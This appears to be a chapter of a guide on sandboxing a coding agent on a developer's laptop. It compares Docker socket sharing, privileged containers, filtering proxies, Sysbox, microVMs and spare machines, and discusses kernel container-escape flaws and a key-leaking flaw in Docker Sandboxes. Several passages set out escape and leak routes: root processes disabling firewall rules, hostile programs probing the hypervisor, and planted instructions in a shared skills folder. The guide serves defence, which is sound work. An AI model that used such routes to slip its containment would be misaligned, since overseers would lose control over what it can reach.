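A separate account, a rootless container or a sandbox is enough for most of what alice asks of her agent. They are not enough when the agent itself has to build and start containers, because the easiest ways to allow that give it control of the laptop. They are also not enough when alice has reason to distrust the code the agent will run, because all three depend on the laptop's kernel and a flaw there can defeat them together.

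### Agents that start containers

In the rootless set-up, alice started the test database herself, in a container next to the agent's. That works well for one database that rarely changes. Suppose the shop has a Compose file that starts a database, a search service and the shop itself, and alice asks the agent to move everything to a newer version of PostgreSQL. The agent has to edit the file, restart the containers, read the errors and try again, perhaps twenty times. If alice has to start the containers herself each time, it will take her all afternoon.

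*Podman, MicroVMs Or The Cloud* (Kaiser, 2026) describes the same problem at the software company Marmelab. Many of Marmelab's applications use Supabase, a database packaged with related services. Supabase's command-line tool starts its own containers and doesn't let developers customize the images. Kaiser wanted to start these containers from inside a Dev Container, which holds a project's whole development environment, and to do so safely with a coding agent in it.

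The simplest way to give an agent access to Docker is to share the host's Docker socket with the agent's container. *Isolation layers*, in Docker's documentation, warns that this gives the agent full access to the developer's environment, because the daemon behind the socket runs as root.

Docker-in-Docker runs a second daemon inside the agent's container, so the agent never contacts the host's daemon. It takes one line of configuration in a Dev Container, but it requires the container to run in privileged mode. That mode removes most of the limits Docker normally puts on a container and exposes the host's disk and the kernel's administrative functions. Kaiser concludes that anyone inside the container can take over the host, whatever firewall or file restrictions the developer has set up around the agent.

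With Docker Desktop, "the host" in both cases is Docker's virtual machine, where the agent can still control every other container.

A filtering proxy sits between the agent and the host daemon's socket and refuses some requests. Kaiser tried one from Tecnativa, which can let an agent list containers, read their logs and inspect their settings, but not start them. When he ran `docker run` through it, it returned a "403 Forbidden" error. This setup suits an agent that is diagnosing a running service, but the agent couldn't start Supabase through it. Even read access can expose passwords, because a container's settings often include them.

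Allowing the proxy to pass `docker run` would bring back the original problem unless the filter also checked the directories and rights requested. Docker supports plugins that do this, but they have had flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports one, CVE-2026-34040, that could let a request through without the plugin checking its contents. The fix for a similar flaw in 2024 had introduced it. A filter in front of a root daemon has to interpret every request exactly as the daemon does, because a single mismatch can give the agent control of the host.

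Kaiser also looked at Sysbox, a replacement for the component of Docker that starts containers. It lets a complete Docker daemon run inside a container without privileged mode. He found the set-up fairly heavy, since it involves a package, two background services and a restart of Docker. Sysbox also works only on Linux, because Docker Desktop doesn't let users install such a component in its virtual machine.

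| Way to let the agent use containers | What the agent can control | Kaiser's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Host's Docker socket shared with its container | The whole host | Not among the solutions he proposes |
| Privileged container with its own daemon | The whole host | Easy to set up, but a big hole in Docker's isolation |
| Filtering proxy before the socket | Whatever the proxy allows | Safer, mostly read-only; couldn't start Supabase |
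| Sysbox | Its own container and those inside it | No privileged mode needed; heavy set-up, Linux only |
| Rootless Podman | Whatever the account running it can reach | Safer, but "Not A Drop-In Replacement" |
| Virtual machine with its own daemon | The virtual machine and whatever alice shares with it | An additional layer of isolation around the container |

For a project that starts a few ordinary containers, a rootless engine under the agent's account is probably the best of these options, since alice may already have one. A virtual machine makes more sense when a tool requires a standard Docker daemon, as Supabase's tool might, or when alice works on a Mac and can't use Sysbox. Kaiser thinks no single solution fits everyone.

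### One kernel for everything

Separate accounts, containers and the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code protect the system only if the kernel checks permissions correctly. A kernel flaw that lets a process skip a check, or alter the kernel memory where its user ID is stored, can let the process become root and escape its container in the same attack.

Several such flaws became public in 2026. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag each let an ordinary user gain root on most major distributions. Borecraft's round-up of security news from June to August describes two more, GhostLock and RefluXFS, which also let attackers escape Docker containers with default settings. Both had public or demonstrated exploits. Borecraft is a minor source, but its account is consistent with the better-documented flaws.

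CodeSmash's *Why I Ditched Docker for Podman (And You Should Too)* lists container escapes going back to 2019, including the kernel flaw Dirty Pipe of March 2022, which let a process overwrite files it was only allowed to read. Some others on the list were flaws in runC, the program that sets up Docker's containers, and a rootless engine does limit the damage from those.

Dirty Frag was public before its patch, so even developers who installed every update the day it appeared were exposed for a time. On 27 May 2026, Docker was still publishing advice for people whose kernels lacked the fix for Copy Fail. Its stopgap used seccomp and similar filters to protect containers on those kernels, but it would not have protected an agent running in a separate account without a container. None of these reports measures how long ordinary laptops stayed unpatched.

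The risk from a kernel flaw depends on what code the agent runs. An attacker must get a working exploit onto the laptop and have the agent, or a program it starts, run it. An agent that edits the web shop and installs well-known libraries is far more likely to delete a file or leak a key than to run such an exploit. If alice asks it to try out twenty unfamiliar repositories overnight, any of them could contain an exploit, and the agent could launch it just by running a test script.

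### What a microVM changes

A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the microVM. To reach the laptop, the program needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, the few devices the hypervisor emulates, or a service the laptop provides to the microVM. Together, these are a much smaller target than the many system calls an ordinary kernel accepts.

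Podman can start a container as a microVM through a component called krun. On Fedora, alice installs the `crun-krun` package and adds `--runtime=krun` to a normal `podman run` command, as Fedora Magazine describes. Images and most options stay the same. To check that the option has taken effect, she can run `uname -a` inside the container, which prints the version of the microVM's kernel.

A few things behave differently from a container:

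- The default memory is too small for a coding agent, and the kernel may kill its processes when memory runs out. Fedora Magazine's example assigns 4096 MiB and four processor cores.
- The machine always boots as root and ignores the user named in the image. A start-up script therefore has to switch to an ordinary user, which Claude Code needs anyway when prompts are off.
- Versions of the underlying library, libkrun, before 1.8 have a bug that stops the Enter key from working in the agent.

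Fedora Magazine's example runs the agent in a microVM, which avoids sharing the host's kernel. The image contains Claude Code and Python tools but no container engine, so the example doesn't show how the agent would start the shop's containers. The magazine doesn't call the microVM a bulletproof boundary, and it recommends a full virtual machine or one in the cloud for software that might be dangerous.

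Docker Sandboxes, a separate product from Docker Desktop, addresses both problems. It runs on Linux, macOS and Windows through the `sbx` command. Each sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel and its own Docker Engine. When the agent runs `docker compose up`, the request goes to the daemon inside the microVM, which has no connection to the laptop's daemon. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs*, a main reason for this design is that agents need a real Docker environment and containers alone don't provide one cleanly. Docker has an interest in this claim because it sells the product, but Kaiser's difficulties with the alternatives support it.

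### Why root inside is acceptable

The agent in a Docker sandbox runs as an ordinary user with full sudo rights. On alice's laptop, those rights would give it root access to her system. Inside the microVM, root can change only that machine's programs, kernel and containers, and `sbx rm` deletes all of them. Docker's documentation states that the boundary is the hypervisor, not the separation between users inside the machine.

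Giving the agent its own virtual machine avoids most of the sudo problems described earlier. The agent can install libvips, start PostgreSQL as a system service and fix a file's ownership without asking alice for a password.

Limits on the agent have to sit outside the microVM, though, because a root process inside could remove them. Kaiser makes a similar point about containers, where a root process can switch off firewall rules or change the certificates programs use to recognize a server. Docker Sandboxes sends all outgoing TCP connections, including web traffic, through a proxy on the laptop that allows only listed destinations. A hostile program with root can also access the microVM's emulated devices directly, which gives it more ways to probe the hypervisor. It may therefore still be worth running an unfamiliar test suite as an ordinary user inside the microVM.

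### A session with the web shop

Here is how alice might have the agent move the shop to the newer PostgreSQL:

1. She moves the real passwords out of the project directory and leaves a file of test passwords in their place.
2. She starts the agent there with `sbx run` and the `--clone` option. The sandbox gets a read-only view of her repository and makes its own copy to work in.
3. The agent edits the Compose file and restarts the containers as often as it likes. When the tests pass, it commits the change.
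4. On the laptop, alice fetches the commits from a Git remote that Docker has added to her repository. She reads them and merges what she wants.
5. She deletes the sandbox with `sbx rm`, along with every image and package in it. If she expects to continue tomorrow, she stops it instead and keeps them.

The first step matters because clone mode stops the agent from changing the project's files but not from reading them. The agent's read-only view covers everything in the project directory, including an `.env` file that Git ignores. A separate clone that alice makes herself would not contain that file.

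### Start-up time and memory

Virtual machines have a reputation for being slow, but published figures for microVMs are low.

Starry Hope's *Run Linux Containers on a Mac With Apple container* reports timings for Apple's free tool, which starts a small virtual machine for every container. On a Mac mini with an M4 chip, starting a machine, running one short command and stopping the machine took 0.563 seconds. The first run took about 4.5 seconds because it also fetched the image. Memory use is less well documented, but TecAdmin's *Docker VMM Now Generally Available* gives a minimum of 4 GB for Docker Desktop with Docker's new hypervisor, which returns idle memory to the laptop.

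| System | Start-up | Memory | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podman with krun | Hundreds of milliseconds | 4096 MiB in the example | A general statement, and a setting for one agent |
| Apple's `container` | 0.563 s for start, command and stop | No figure given | One measurement, with the image already on the Mac |
| Firecracker, a microVM system from Amazon | 125 ms | Under 5 MB of overhead | Its specification, before any software runs inside |
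| Docker Desktop with Docker VMM | No figure given | At least 4 GB allocated | One machine shared by all containers |

Docker warns readers not to apply Firecracker's figures to Docker Sandboxes, which use a different implementation, and gives no figures of its own. A half-second delay hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour, but memory does, because compilers and databases need as much of it inside a microVM as outside. On a laptop with 16 GB, alice could probably run two 4 GB virtual machines alongside her editor and browser, but not five.

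Docker's sandboxes also use more disk space, because each one downloads and stores its own copy of every image it needs instead of sharing images with the laptop or other sandboxes. In its article, Docker calls this "Wasteful. Worth it." That is fair for one long session, but a developer who creates and deletes several sandboxes a day will spend much longer waiting for downloads than for the machines to start.

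### Shared folders and forwarded logins

A microVM protects what alice keeps out of it. But to be useful, the agent needs her code and some way to reach outside services, and both connect the microVM back to the laptop.

If alice starts `sbx run` without `--clone`, Docker gives the agent full write access to the current directory. The agent can then edit Git hooks, build scripts and editor settings, which later run on the laptop with her rights. An ordinary sandbox has the same problem. Docker advises treating the agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger.

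Sharing a directory can also expose files outside it. A hard link is a second name for the same file on disk, so if a file in the project is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can read and change the outside file too. Some package managers save space by hard-linking a project's libraries to a common store in the home directory, so a change to a library in one project could affect other projects.

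Docker Sandboxes forwards the developer's SSH agent into the microVM by default. An SSH agent (no relation to the coding agent) is a small background program on Linux and macOS that holds a developer's unlocked keys and uses them on request. The private keys never leave the laptop, but any process in the sandbox can log in with them through the SSH agent, so a hostile library could log in to alice's servers for as long as the sandbox runs. Alice can list the available keys by running `ssh-add -l` inside the sandbox. If the shop's tests don't need them, she should turn forwarding off.

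According to Docker, a few smaller connections need checking as well:

- MCP servers that alice registers to run locally do so on the laptop, outside the microVM, with the laptop's permissions. If one of them starts a container, it uses the laptop's own Docker.
- Supported agents share a folder of skills (stored instructions and scripts) with other sandboxes. The documentation describes it as read-only by default in one place and writable in another, so alice should check the setting. A hostile program that can write there could leave instructions for an agent in a different sandbox.
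- The default list of permitted destinations includes broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. `sbx policy ls` prints the list.

A sandbox can also put text on the laptop's clipboard, though it can't read what is already there. Docker suggests checking the clipboard after running untrusted code, before pasting anything.

### The credential flaw of November 2026

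Docker Sandboxes is meant to keep the developer's access keys out of the microVM. A proxy on the laptop holds the real key and adds it to outgoing requests. AI Engineering from Scratch's *Docker Sandboxes and Docker Agent 101*, a manual based on a recorded run of version 0.47.0, partly confirms this by showing that the setting for the Anthropic key inside the sandbox contained only the placeholder "proxy-managed". But the product is proprietary, so outsiders can't read its source code to check how the proxy decides where to send the real key.

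On 30 November 2026 Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes controlled where a developer's keys could be sent. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that a developer may get from somebody else. Before a kit can use a key, the developer sees where the key will go and approves the request. Docker recorded the approved destinations but didn't enforce them afterwards, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). A malicious update to an approved kit could therefore have the key sent to an attacker's server without a new prompt. The log listed the connection as allowed and didn't mention the key.

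Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a dummy Anthropic key on his own machine. Thirteen services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, share the affected code. By default every sandbox on a machine uses the same stored keys, so one bad kit could expose a key alice uses for all her projects. Nobody has reported an attack. Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 on an older severity scale and 6.9 on a newer one, where Docker rated it 5.6. They disagree about whether to count damage to the account behind a stolen key. That damage is the whole problem for alice, so Kennedy's higher scores seem to fit her situation better.

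The flaw affects versions from 0.43.0, released on 15 September, up to but not including 0.55.0. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations and, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, treats any approval without a recorded destination as missing. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade at once, review the approvals they have given and replace their keys if they notice anything suspicious. Since the log didn't show when a key leaked, anyone who used a third-party kit during the eleven affected weeks might as well replace the keys even if nothing looks wrong. PCQuest adds that keys with narrow permissions limit the harm, and suggests watching bills and repository activity. The research covered sandboxes on the developer's own machine, and nobody has established whether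 Docker's cloud version had the same flaw.

An earlier flaw let a program in a sandbox write to a directory that the user had shared as read-only, according to *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. Docker first showed the product in December 2025, and OSTechNix describes it as changing fast, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

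Neither case required a program to break through the hypervisor. The same was true of two flaws that the security firm BeyondTrust described in September in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the microVM isolation held, but that an attacker could run commands inside the machine and read the temporary Amazon credentials attached to it. The harm depended on what those credentials allowed. BeyondTrust recommends attaching none where the code doesn't need them. Alice can apply the same rule to her own sandbox, for instance by giving the agent a GitHub token that covers only the web shop.

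### A spare or remote machine

The simplest alternative is a second computer, such as an old laptop with a fresh installation of Ubuntu or a rented server. Alice makes the agent an administrator there, lets it use Docker freely and keeps nothing else on it. The machine shares no kernel or hypervisor with her own laptop, and she doesn't have to learn a new tool.

She logs in to the virtual machine over SSH and collects the agent's commits with `git fetch`, as she would with a separate account. SSH doesn't forward her keys by default, which is the safer setting. The agent again needs its own limited credentials, and none that would let it log in to her laptop.

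A spare machine in Alice's home is still on her network, where it may reach her laptop's shared folders, a backup drive or the router's settings page. Many routers offer a guest network that can keep it apart from her other devices. A rented server is outside her home network but costs money while it runs, and some providers attach credentials for their own services to each server, as in the AgentCore case. Alice should remove those credentials before the agent starts.

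Hosted services handle most of the set-up. Kaiser's examples include Claude Code on the web and GitHub Codespaces. These services suit an agent that should keep working after alice closes her laptop, but her code is then on another company's computers, and she depends on that company to isolate its customers from each other.

Cleaning up is slower than with a microVM. If alice suspects that something hostile has run as root on the spare laptop, she has to reinstall the operating system, which takes perhaps an hour. She can delete a rented server and start another from a saved copy, if she made the copy before the agent first ran.
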